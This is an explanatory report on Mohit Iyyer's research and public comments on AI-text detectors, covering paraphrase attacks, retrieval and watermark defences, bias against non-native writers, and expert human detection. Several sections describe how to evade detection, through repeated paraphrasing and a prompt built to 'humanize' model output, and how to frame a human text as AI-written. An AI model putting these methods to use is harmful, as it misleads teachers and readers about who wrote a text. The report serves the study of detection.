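# Mohit Iyyer's public statements on AI-text detectors, 2023 to 2026

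## What did Iyyer's group show about AI-text detectors in 2023?

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Interest in detectors grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, because the chatbot could write a passable essay or a fake news article on request.

Mohit Iyyer, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has worked on AI-text detectors since 2023. His field is natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. In his CV, Iyyer (2025) lists a doctorate from Maryland in 2017, a year at the Allen Institute for AI, and a faculty post at the University of Massachusetts Amherst from 2018 until he returned to Maryland in 2025. Only a few of the papers he lists are about detection, and the rest cover topics such as question answering, parsing, machine translation and story generation. His homepage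 lists four current interests, the last of which is making detectors robust to attacks such as paraphrasing.

The main contribution from Iyyer's group in 2023 was *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023). In it, Krishna and colleagues showed that rewording AI-written text with a second model gets much of it past the detectors available at the time, and they proposed a detection method that holds up better. Kalpesh Krishna, then Iyyer's doctoral student, was first author, Yixiao Song and Marzena Karpinska were co-authors, and Iyyer and John Wieting were joint advisors. They posted the paper in March 2023 and published it later that year in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its claims are those of all five people, and Iyyer has discussed it in his own name only in a few talk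 abstracts.

### How detectors work

The most familiar kind of detector is a classifier, a model trained on texts by people and texts by language models to tell them apart. OpenAI trained one using the outputs of 34 language models and withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Statistical tests instead measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and machine-written text tends to consist of words with high probabilities. DetectGPT, an open-source test from early 2023, makes slightly altered copies of a passage and checks whether the original is more probable than the copies, which is usually true of AI-written text. Krishna and colleagues also classify GPTZero, a closed-source tool also from early 2023, as a statistical test.

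A watermark is a statistical signal that the generator plants in the text as it writes. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, describe the scheme that Iyyer's group tested. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before choosing each token, the generator uses the preceding one to seed a random number generator, which marks a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as "green". The generator then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens $s$ in a text of $T$ tokens and compute

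$$z = \frac{s - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, a 200-token text written by a person should contain about 50 green tokens. A text with 90 has a $z$ of about 6.5, which would almost never happen by chance.

The remaining approach is retrieval, which Krishna and colleagues proposed as their defence. The company that runs the model keeps a record of everything the model generates, and the detector searches that record for the suspect text. Unlike trained classifiers, watermarks and retrieval both need the company's cooperation.

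### Why the false positive rate comes first

Most detectors give a text a score and label it AI-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. The detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of AI-written texts that the detector labels as AI-written, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it labels as AI-written. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A program that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% but is useless, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate.

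Krishna and colleagues set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human-written texts, then compared detection rates. They added that even 1% is probably too high in practice. At that rate, a college that checks 1,000 honest essays should expect to accuse about ten innocent students. Many other papers report the AUC, a number that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The AUC covers all possible thresholds, including ones that no school could tolerate, and the group recommended against relying on it.

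### The paraphrase attack

The researchers wanted to test whether detectors still work on paraphrased text. Nearly all paraphrasing models of the time rewrote one sentence at a time, which made them poorly suited to this test because fake articles and homework run to paragraphs. So the group built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that rewrites whole paragraphs and takes the surrounding text into account. The training data came from the group's earlier work on literary translation. When two translators have put the same foreign novel into English, their matching paragraphs are paraphrases of each other, and the researchers extracted 6.3 million pairs from such translations. Users can set how much DIPPER changes the vocabulary and how much it reorders the content.

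The AI-written text came from GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019; OPT-13B, a mid-sized one; and text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI. They continued Wikipedia passages and answered questions that call for a long reply, producing about 300 tokens each time. The five detectors were a watermark, DetectGPT, GPTZero, OpenAI's classifier and RankGen, which Iyyer's group had trained to recognise well-written continuations, not to detect AI text. DIPPER paraphrased each text once.

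The table shows detection rates for the Wikipedia task, in percent, before and after the heaviest paraphrasing the group tried. The false positive rate is 1% unless the table lists another.

| Detector | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100.0 → 57.2 | 99.9 → 52.8 | not tested |
| DetectGPT | 70.3 → 4.6 | 14.3 → 0.3 | 26.5 → 4.5 (at a 20% false positive rate) |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6 → 14.8 | 11.3 → 10.0 | 30.0 → 15.6 |
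| GPTZero | 13.9 → 1.2 | 8.7 → 1.0 | 7.1 → 1.8 |
| RankGen | 13.5 → 28.5 | 3.2 → 13.5 | 1.2 → 7.3 |

The paper's abstract leads with a drop in DetectGPT's detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6% after paraphrasing. Those figures are correct at a 1% false positive rate, but they are for text from GPT2-XL, which was already four years old. On text from GPT-3.5, the closest model in the experiment to ChatGPT, DetectGPT detected none of the text at that rate even before paraphrasing, so the researchers had to allow a 20% false positive rate to measure the effect of paraphrasing.

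Most of these detectors performed poorly even without paraphrasing. GPTZero caught 7.1% of unparaphrased GPT-3.5 text. Only the watermark, and DetectGPT on the oldest model, had detection rates high enough to fall much, and the watermark still caught more than half of the paraphrased texts. In some tests paraphrasing hardly affected OpenAI's classifier, whose detection rate on GPT-3.5's answers to questions went from 40.5% to 38.1%. RankGen's detection rate rose, which the researchers attributed to paraphrases being worse continuations of the prompt. The non-watermark detectors were therefore both fragile and weak, and for the newest generator the weakness was the bigger problem. Krishna and colleagues advised against using them, calling them "not useful in their current state". They were judging the tools of early 2023, and detectors have changed a good deal since.

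The attack would prove little if DIPPER garbled the texts, so the group checked whether its paraphrases kept the original meaning. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, between 88% and almost 100% of them scored above 0.76, the typical score for pairs of human paraphrases. Three English teachers and editors then compared 60 originals with their paraphrases on a five-point scale. They gave one of the top two marks, "approximately" or "nearly" equivalent, in 81% of ratings, and in 70% at the setting that changed vocabulary most. The three chose the same mark for only 28% of the pairs, but were usually within a point of each other. DIPPER sometimes changed invented names or left content out.

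The readers saw only paraphrases made without reordering, but the 4.6% detection rate comes from a setting that also reordered the content, so only the automatic measure supports that figure. At the same vocabulary setting without reordering, DetectGPT's detection rate on GPT2-XL fell to 8.7%, so the conclusion still holds.

### The retrieval defence

The defence uses the fact that a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original. It works like this:

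1. The provider stores every text that its model generates, together with a numerical representation of the content.
2. Someone, say a teacher, submits a suspect text, and the system represents it in the same way.
3. The system compares the suspect text with every stored text and keeps the highest similarity score.
4. If that score exceeds a threshold, the system reports the text as AI-written.

An exact copy always matches. A paraphrase scores lower, but it should still be more similar to its source than an unrelated human text is. The group tried two ways to measure similarity. BM25, an old search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight, did better than a neural measure of meaning.

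Retrieval caught 96% to 98% of the most heavily paraphrased answers, depending on the generator, when it searched a record of 3,000 answers from the model under test. The best rival detector caught 55.8% on GPT2-XL and 38.1% on GPT-3.5. A commercial service stores far more texts, and each one increases the chance that a human text will resemble something in the record, so the researchers repeated the test with two collections of 15 million generated texts. At a 1% false positive rate, retrieval caught 97.3% of paraphrases in the collection modelled on books and 80.4% in the one modelled on Wikipedia.

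How well this method would work at a large provider's scale is uncertain. Krishna and colleagues described the loss of accuracy in larger records as quite small and cited their result for books, where accuracy fell by one percentage point as the record grew from 1 million to 15 million texts. On Wikipedia, it fell by almost ten points with the same growth. They estimated that a provider answering five million queries a day would hold nearly two billion texts after a year, more than a hundred times the largest record they tested. Only a large provider could run a test of that size. Storage is a smaller concern than accuracy, since the researchers put ChatGPT's output at about five terabytes a month, and they expected better search methods to help with accuracy.

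The group acknowledged that retrieval has other limits. It requires the provider to cooperate and run the search service. One company's record cannot identify another company's output, and people who run an open model on their own machines leave no record, a weakness that watermarks share. Retrieval is also less effective on short texts. It caught fewer than a quarter of 20-token paraphrases, and its detection rate levelled off only at around 50 tokens. Models also recite famous passages from their training data, so a simple lookup could label the Gettysburg Address as AI-written. To address this, the group suggested searching the training data too.

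### Objections and replies

Another team, based mostly at Maryland, had reached a gloomier view in the same month. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a ceiling on the performance of any detector. Let $TV$ be the total variation distance between human and AI text, a number that runs from 0, when the two are statistically identical, to 1, when they never overlap. Then

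$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

At a distance of 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUC of 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that the distance shrinks as models get better at imitating people, and supported this with small simulations and estimates for GPT-2.

Krishna and colleagues answered that the theorem does not apply to retrieval, because searching past outputs works however human the prose is. This seems right, since the theorem describes a detector that sees only a text and has to guess which of two sources produced it, while a provider with a log also has a record of what its model wrote. Watermarks can also avoid the theorem's limit. Sadasivan and colleagues note that a watermark can keep the distance between the two sources high, though they argue that paraphrasing lowers it again.

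In a later revision of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues used DIPPER to attack retrieval directly. The database held 1,000 passages from a small model, each about 300 tokens long. Retrieval still caught almost all of them after one paraphrase, but its accuracy fell below about 60% after five successive rounds. Krishna and colleagues had considered repeated paraphrasing and set it aside in a footnote because the text would drift too far from its original meaning. The ratings that Sadasivan and colleagues collected partly support both sides. Raters gave 61% of the fifth-round paraphrases one of the top two marks for preserving content, which means that a large minority had drifted noticeably, though this would matter less to a spammer than to a student.

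Their other attack makes human writing look AI-generated. If somebody asks the chatbot to paraphrase another person's essay, the provider stores the paraphrase, and the human original then matches the record. This worked every time in their test, and their example is a teacher who frames an innocent student. Sadasivan and colleagues had warned that storing users' conversations could cause serious privacy problems. Krishna and colleagues, who had listed privacy among their own limitations, proposed to open the service only to trusted users such as college teachers, which makes the example of the teacher awkward for their defence. They also suggested plain yes-or-no answers and a cap on queries. They argued that detection is reason enough to override, for a time, requests to delete personal data under European law. Because they are computer scientists, this legal argument deserves less weight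 than their measurements.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues defended watermarks. They paraphrased watermarked text with DIPPER and GPT-3.5, and found that the AUC stayed above 0.9 for texts that were originally about 600 tokens long. They also paid 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages by hand, with prizes for those who did it best. The students weakened the watermark more than either model did, but it was still detectable on average after about 800 tokens, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

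The explanation is that paraphrasers reuse some of the original phrases, and every leftover tips the count of green tokens a little. If each token is still a fraction $\varepsilon$ more likely to be green than chance would make it, the length needed for detection is

$$T = \frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\gamma\,\varepsilon^2}$$

When the remaining watermark signal halves, detecting it takes four times as much text. This is compatible with the 57% detection rate in the DIPPER paper, which comes from 300-token texts and one strict threshold. Longer texts can make up for a weaker signal, which helps with checking essays but does little for product reviews. Repeated paraphrasing also remains a problem. Sadasivan and colleagues pushed the watermark's detection rate below 20% on 300-token texts after five rounds, and left longer texts for future work.

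Kirchenbauer and colleagues partly confirmed the retrieval result from Iyyer's group. Retrieval matched or beat the watermark on machine-paraphrased text, but it did worse when AI-written fragments made up only a tenth or a quarter of a longer human-written document, because the surrounding text diluted the match. They also doubted that detection belongs in classrooms, since a false accusation does serious harm and a correct one adds very little to what students learn.

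### What Iyyer said about it himself

Iyyer described the work in two talk abstracts that year. In the abstract for *On using large language models to translate literary works*, a talk at New York University on 13 April, Iyyer (2023) wrote that passing ChatGPT's text through an external paraphrasing model "is enough to fool current detectors". He added that the retrieval method "also has its own limitations". The first remark goes slightly further than the paper. The experiments used a GPT-3.5 model other than ChatGPT, and the watermark, which he names among the vulnerable detectors, still caught more than half of the heavily paraphrased texts.

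In the abstract of his 6 November talk at the University of Pennsylvania, available in Penn NLP's *CLunch Archive*, Iyyer gave a reason for detection unrelated to cheating, which was that future language models should not have to learn from text "generated by their inferior predecessors". He listed paraphrasing, translation and cropping as attacks, and again warned that his own remedy "comes with issues of its own".

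In *Rethinking evaluation in the age of large language models*, a talk at Maryland on 18 October, Iyyer (2023) argued that benchmarks were becoming obsolete. The talk's abstract does not mention detectors. His CV also lists a talk at MIT that November and local news interviews about ChatGPT, but no press coverage of DIPPER. There appears to be no public abstract of the MIT talk, and no interview or post on X from 2023 in which he discusses the paper.

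His plainest statement of what he thought in 2023 dates from April 2025. In another abstract, Iyyer (2025), in *Is detecting AI-generated text a fool's errand?*, recalled having been "skeptical about classifier-based detection" because simple paraphrasing had tricked the classifiers in his group's experiments. Watermarking had "seemed like a better bet". (The abstract closes by asking, as a joke, whether a language model wrote it.)

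The group's data support Iyyer's recollection about watermarks, but they support it less well on classifiers. The DIPPER experiments included only one purpose-built classifier, OpenAI's, which performed poorly even before paraphrasing. The detector whose performance dropped sharply was DetectGPT, which is a statistical test. Other results from the period were more favourable to classifiers. Sadasivan and colleagues found that trained detectors withstood paraphrasing better than statistical tests did. They reported that an older OpenAI classifier, tested on text from the GPT-2 family it was built to recognise, fell from 100% to about 92% after one light paraphrase, although they also reported a fall to 60%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that RADAR, a classifier trained to resist paraphrasing, was reasonably effective on machine-paraphrased text. These results left room for a much better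 classifier than the one Iyyer's group had tested, as he said himself in 2025 after his group tried a newer one in a study of human readers.

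## What did he say about policing AI use in education?

Iyyer made his clearest public comment on cheating with AI in a Boston Globe article dated 30 April 2023, *Months after ChatGPT’s noisy debut, colleges take differing approaches* (Fox, 2023). His group had posted the DIPPER paper the month before. Iyyer, then at UMass Amherst, said the university had recently amended its academic conduct policy to prohibit AI tools unless the instructor expressly allowed them. "But it's not possible to enforce this," he said.

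Iyyer called his colleagues' practice "very ad hoc". Some were teaching as normal, some had banned AI, and others allowed it for certain assignments or for everything. His CV lists 168 students in his advanced natural language processing course that spring, but Fox does not report what AI use he allowed in it.

Iyyer was talking about enforcing a rule. Fox does not quote him on detectors or false accusations, and attributes the article's one criticism of detection software to "some educators". Iyyer gave no reason for his remark in the article. The DIPPER results would explain it well, but there was also a simpler possible reason, since a Boston University student told Fox that classmates were using ChatGPT against their professors' instructions and nobody had caught them.

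Taken literally, Iyyer's remark is too strong, since a teacher can enforce a ban in a supervised exam. It is more accurate for work done at home. In later guidance for instructors, UMass Amherst concedes that there is "no failsafe way" to prevent AI use on unmonitored work.

His CV also lists five local broadcasts from 2023 on language models and ChatGPT: one on GBH, two on WWLP and two on Western Mass News. A Western Mass News report of 17 August covered how colleges were adjusting to ChatGPT, and one of the WWLP segments was about AI disrupting critical thinking. No transcript of any of the five appears to be public.

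Iyyer does not advise instructors to use or avoid detectors in any of his recorded comments on teaching. The closest statement is the judgment he and his coauthors made in the DIPPER paper about the detectors of early 2023, which concerns accuracy, not classroom policy.

### The danger of false accusation

The best-known evidence on false accusations is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The Stanford team ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. For comparison, they also tested 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People wrote all the essays, so any flag was a mistake.

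The average false positive rate was 61.2% on the TOEFL essays and 5.2% on the American ones. The seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and only two were flagged by none. Even the American rate is about five times the 1% that Krishna and colleagues had considered probably too high.

Liang and colleagues explained the gap by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

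$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Common words in simple sentences have low perplexity, so a detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of AI will also flag text by people who write with a limited vocabulary. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

The team then had ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. When it made the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. When it simplified the word choices in the American essays, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays and a flag was no longer clearly wrong. The decrease is harder to dismiss, because the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays far less often after a chatbot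 had worked on them.

The study was small, and its two groups differed in age and writing task as well as in language. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2. They still "strongly caution" against using detectors in education, particularly on the work of non-native speakers. For future tools, they recommended watermarks and methods like DetectGPT, the detector that DIPPER had weakened most.

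A misconduct finding is riskier for international students, because suspension or expulsion can put their visas at risk. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes a case at Johns Hopkins University, where Taylor Hahn taught. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that had added AI detection that April, labelled more than 90% of one student's paper as AI-generated. The student immediately produced drafts and annotated readings, which convinced Hahn that the tool was wrong. Over the semester he noticed that it flagged international students much more often than others.

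### Later tests

Turnitin disputed that its tool had this bias. Its chief product officer told The Markup that the company had trained the tool on multilingual students' writing and that its unfinished research had so far shown no gap. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin later reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Independent tests matter more than these claims, because Turnitin was assessing its own product.

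Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same two sets of English essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays (about 21 of 91) and none of the American ones. They called this notable progress, since the best of the seven detectors in 2023 had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. It is progress, but all the essays Plagramme wrongly flagged were still by non-native speakers.

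Perplexity does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because Plagramme's scores on these essays were almost unrelated to it. The team ran its main experiment in Czech and found no systematic bias in three kinds of detector. Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native schoolchildren. The non-native essays had higher perplexity, probably because grammatical errors make words less predictable and learners have many chances to make them in Czech. The problem of low perplexity in non-native writing may therefore be partly specific to English.

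A much larger study, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), compared each of 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. This changed the style but kept the author and content the same, which avoided comparing different groups of writers. On documents from before ChatGPT, false positive rates across 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. The team used the detectors as published, so the worst rates were probably largely due to thresholds that did not suit academic prose.

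Style clearly affects some detectors, but simple English isn't the whole problem, because editing lowered the false positive rate for one detector and raised it for another. MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged 16.7% of the originals and 7.6% of the edited versions. For Fast-DetectGPT, a successor to DetectGPT, the rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study included no native-speaking writers for comparison and no commercial detectors, and one of its three authors works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

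Some researchers think the 2023 finding is out of date. Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?*, called the claim of bias "ludicrous" for 2026, citing the reliability of Pangram, a commercial detector. He allowed that it might have been true in 2023, when, he wrote, neither Pangram nor GPTZero existed. But GPTZero did exist then, and Iyyer's group tested it that year. Chakrabarty's case for Pangram is stronger, because Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured error rates near zero for it. But part of his evidence is a check of published fiction by Zimbabwean writers, which is a poor guide to how a detector treats a language learner's essay. Plagramme's 23.1% also shows that at least one commercial tool still had the problem, so whether a college should worry depends on which detector it has bought.

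### How evasion weakens a flag

A teacher looking at a flagged essay wants to know how likely it is that the student wrote it. That depends on the detector's false positive rate, how many students use AI, and how many of those students the detector catches.

Suppose a college checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written, with a detector that has a 1% false positive rate. It will wrongly flag 9 of the 900 human-written essays. If its detection rate matches the DIPPER paper's headline figures for DetectGPT, it will catch 70.3% of the AI-written essays before paraphrasing and 4.6% after.

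| AI users who paraphrase | AI-written essays flagged | Human-written essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 9 | 11% |
| Half | 37.5 | 9 | 19% |
| All | 4.6 | 9 | 66% |

In general, with a false positive rate $f$, a detection rate $d$ and a share $p$ of essays that are AI-written, the share of flags that are wrong is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + dp}$$

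An honest student's chance of being flagged stays at 1 in 100 when other students paraphrase AI text. But once most AI users evade detection this way, most of the flagged students are honest, so a flag is weaker evidence of cheating. A teacher who does not know how many students paraphrase cannot tell which row of the table applies.

The share of AI users matters just as much. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written and nobody paraphrased, about 58% of the flags would be wrong. The false positive rate can matter even more. If all the honest students in the first example wrote like the TOEFL candidates, a detector with Plagramme's 23.1% rate would wrongly flag about 208 of them. Even if it also caught every AI-written essay, two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

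These figures illustrate the logic and do not predict what happens in a real college. DetectGPT's rates come from Wikipedia-style passages written by a 2019 model, and a detector with a much lower false positive rate would produce far fewer wrong flags. But it is realistic to assume that students will evade detection. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays and then, with one extra prompt that a student could also use, rewrite them in more literary language. The highest detection rate among their seven detectors fell from 100% to 13%.

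### What universities do now

Few colleges turned detection off at first. Starting in June 2023, Turnitin let institutions hide its AI score. Turnitin said that only 2% of its customers had done so by the end of July. The University of Pittsburgh was one of them. Its teaching centre tried several detectors and decided that false positives were too common to justify using any.

UMass Amherst has since also deactivated Turnitin's AI detection. In its guidance, the university says that detectors are unreliable, that they have higher false positive rates for non-native speakers and students with learning differences, and that punitive approaches damage trust. The guidance's sources include Liang and colleagues and Sadasivan and colleagues, but not the DIPPER paper. There is no evidence that Iyyer had any part in the decision.

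UMass advises instructors to state clearly which tools they allow, collect some writing in class as a baseline, and ask students about suspicious work without accusing them. It also suggests letting students withdraw a submission once if they have second thoughts. The guidance lists warning signs such as an inconsistent voice, generic answers and unnaturally flawless formatting. Nobody has given a false positive rate for these signs. UMass acknowledges that a teacher's suspicion can be wrong, just as a detector can, and treats the signs as reasons for a conversation rather than proof.

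Other colleges have gone the opposite way. In Sharkey (2026), *AI Detectors in College Classrooms*, an academic reports that colleges are increasingly connecting Turnitin and Pangram to Canvas, the software students use to hand in work, so that Pangram scans submissions automatically. Sharkey's first reaction was "That's too much." This is one person's experience, so it doesn't show how many colleges do this.

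Professors are also arguing about what should count as proof of cheating. An Atlantic article described professors becoming judges of AI use. In *Moral Lessons From the Demoralized*, Collins (2026) objected that the article's author had never asked how good the professors' evidence was. She asked what the standards of evidence should be if faculty alone decide who has cheated.

Better detectors would solve only part of the problem of policing AI use. In *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*, Palmer (2026) found no consensus among academics on where acceptable AI help becomes dishonesty. Under the policy Iyyer described in 2023, the same AI-written paragraph could be legitimate in one UMass class and misconduct in another, but a detector would give it the same score in both.

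## Why did his later work find AI text easier to detect?

After the DIPPER paper, Iyyer's group kept working on watermarks, which had survived paraphrasing better than the other detectors then in use. Ordinary watermarks need the cooperation of the company that runs the model. *PostMark* (Chang, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), which Iyyer co-authored, described a watermark that a third party can add to a finished text.

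### A watermark added afterwards

PostMark works by slipping extra words into the text:

1. An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The system compares those numbers with a secret table, which pairs each of 3,266 common words with the numbers for some random document. It takes the closest matches and drops the words that suit the text least.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the text to include the remaining words. By default, their number is 12% of the text's word count.
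4. To check a suspect text, the system builds a word list from it in the same way and counts how many of the listed words, or close synonyms, appear in it.

A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, so it should produce nearly the same list. PostMark withstood paraphrasing moderately well. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 99.4% of GPT-4 texts. After GPT-3.5 reworded every sentence, PostMark caught 59.4% of Wikipedia-style passages and 65% of answers to questions. The detection rate of the only competing method that also needed no access to the model's internals fell from about 99% to below 2%.

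PostMark made the text longer and slightly worse. GPT-4's passages grew from 301 tokens to 507 on average, and some of the additions were padding. In a scene about a man planting explosives, GPT-4o added that his planning was "a testament to his expertise in defense tactics". In biographies written by a small Llama model, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 40.2% to 37.3%, about the same loss as with two other watermarks. Inserting more words made the watermark easier to detect after paraphrasing but lowered the quality of the prose. At an insertion rate of 30%, PostMark caught 98% of paraphrased texts, and an AI judge rated the watermarked version at least as good as the original in only 55% of cases, down from 64% at the default setting.

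These figures are from 2024, and newer models have replaced both the generators and the paraphraser. In mid-2024, a single paraphrase still got more than a third of GPT-4's texts past the group's own watermark.

### Five readers and 300 articles

The group got very different results once it tested people. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) measured how well readers recognise AI-written articles and ran automatic detectors on the same texts. They posted the paper in January 2025 and published it that July at ACL, a leading conference on natural language processing.

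The study used 300 non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Half came from eight American publications, such as the New York Times and National Geographic. A model wrote the other half, using the title, subtitle and approximate length of each published article. Readers saw the articles in random order and without titles, so they could not match the pairs. They labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and explained their decision in a paragraph.

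The researchers hired native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and paid $2 per article, or roughly $15 to $30 an hour. Four of the first five people hired never used language models or did not use them for writing, and they did little better than guess. On average, these four caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, with a confidence of 4.03. One of them used language models every day, so familiarity alone was not enough to make someone good at detecting AI text.

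The fifth person edited AI-generated text daily and was almost always right. The researchers therefore recruited another ten frequent users who had worked as writers or editors, and gave them five articles that most of the original group had misjudged. Five passed this trial, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the full first batch. Those four and the original high scorer became the study's "experts".

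The paper's title therefore overstates the result. Most of the ten additional frequent users did not qualify, although the trial was deliberately hard and some who failed might have done well on ordinary articles. The researchers also used the first batch to select the experts, so only the other four batches, with 240 new articles, test them fairly.

Each batch used a different kind of AI text. The first two contained plain articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the third, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles. The fourth came from o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model released while the study was under way. For the fifth, the researchers built a humanizer. They paid each expert $45 to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone using it.

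The table shows detection rates in percent, with false positive rates in brackets. One article changes a rate by about three points.

| | GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five experts | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Expert 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| Expert 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
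| Expert 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| Expert 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Expert 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
| Pangram, version for humanized text | 100 (0) | 100 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (10) |
| Pangram, standard version | 100 (0) | 100 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 90 (7) |
| GPTZero | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) | 77 (0) | 47 (3) |
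| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 (0) | 97 (3) | 57 (3) | 87 (0) | 23 (3) |
| Binoculars, most accurate setting | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 60 (7) | 73 (0) | 7 (0) |
| Binoculars, low false positive setting | 97 (0) | 80 (0) | 13 (0) | 10 (0) | 0 (0) |
| RADAR | 67 (0) | 0 (0) | 10 (3) | 0 (3) | 0 (3) |

By majority vote, the experts missed one of the 150 AI-written articles and wrongly flagged none of the 150 human-written ones. Pangram's version for humanized text also missed one but wrongly flagged four human-written articles, although Russell and colleagues write that Pangram matched the experts. GPTZero almost never flagged a human-written article but missed more than half of the humanized ones. The three open-source tools (Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and RADAR) caught fewer than a quarter of the humanized articles.

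The researchers also tried using chatbots as detectors. The highest detection rate came from GPT-4o when it was given the experts' guidebook and told to explain its answer. It caught 78% of the AI articles overall, with a false positive rate of 10.7%, but only one of the 30 humanized articles.

The experts were much less reliable one at a time. Expert 3 missed every humanized article, and Expert 2 wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human articles in the Claude batch. Averaged over all five people and all five batches, a single expert caught 87% of the AI articles and had a false positive rate of 5.6%. Voting helped because the experts rarely made the same mistake. If each of five readers wrongly flags a share $f$ of human texts, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of them flag the same text is

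$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k} f^k (1-f)^{5-k}$$

With $f = 0.056$, this is about 0.16%. Real readers' mistakes are never fully independent, but these five did look for different things.

### What the experts noticed

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, more than any other clue. They knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament". Sentence structure came up in 36%, including the habit of listing exactly three items. Originality came up in 24%, because AI articles seemed safe and humourless, and stilted quotations in 22%. The experts also noticed problems with clarity (20%), such as over-explaining and irrelevant detail, and a formal style (12%) that lacked slang, contractions and filler words.

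Only Expert 1 noticed that the same names recurred among the made-up people in the AI-generated articles. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Expert 4 focused on flow and specific detail, while Expert 5 considered whether the quotations sounded like real speech.

The four non-experts looked at some of the same features but misread them. They took any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse was true. This matters for teachers because UMass Amherst's guidance lists similar warning signs, and an untrained reader can feel sure about them and still be wrong half the time.

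The experts' mistakes came from relying too heavily on one clue. Expert 3 treated contractions and slang as proof of a human author, which failed when o1-pro began to use them. Expert 2 relied on a list of AI words learned from ChatGPT and had never used Claude. When experts wrongly flagged a human article, they often pointed to a word like "delve" that the journalist had used. Only one AI article got past the vote, o1-pro's piece on a telescope that might find a ninth planet. The three experts who paid most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure found too little in either to object to.

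### How far the result reaches

Five people are enough to show that very accurate detection is possible, but not how common the skill is. The perfect record on human articles is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a panel with a true false positive rate of 1% would still classify 150 human articles without a mistake about 22% of the time.

All the human articles were edited professional journalism in American English. The study included no student essays or writing by language learners, the group whose work detectors had most often mistaken for AI text in 2023. A pilot with stories from Reddit was of little use because the human authors' capital letters and abbreviations made their stories easy to identify.

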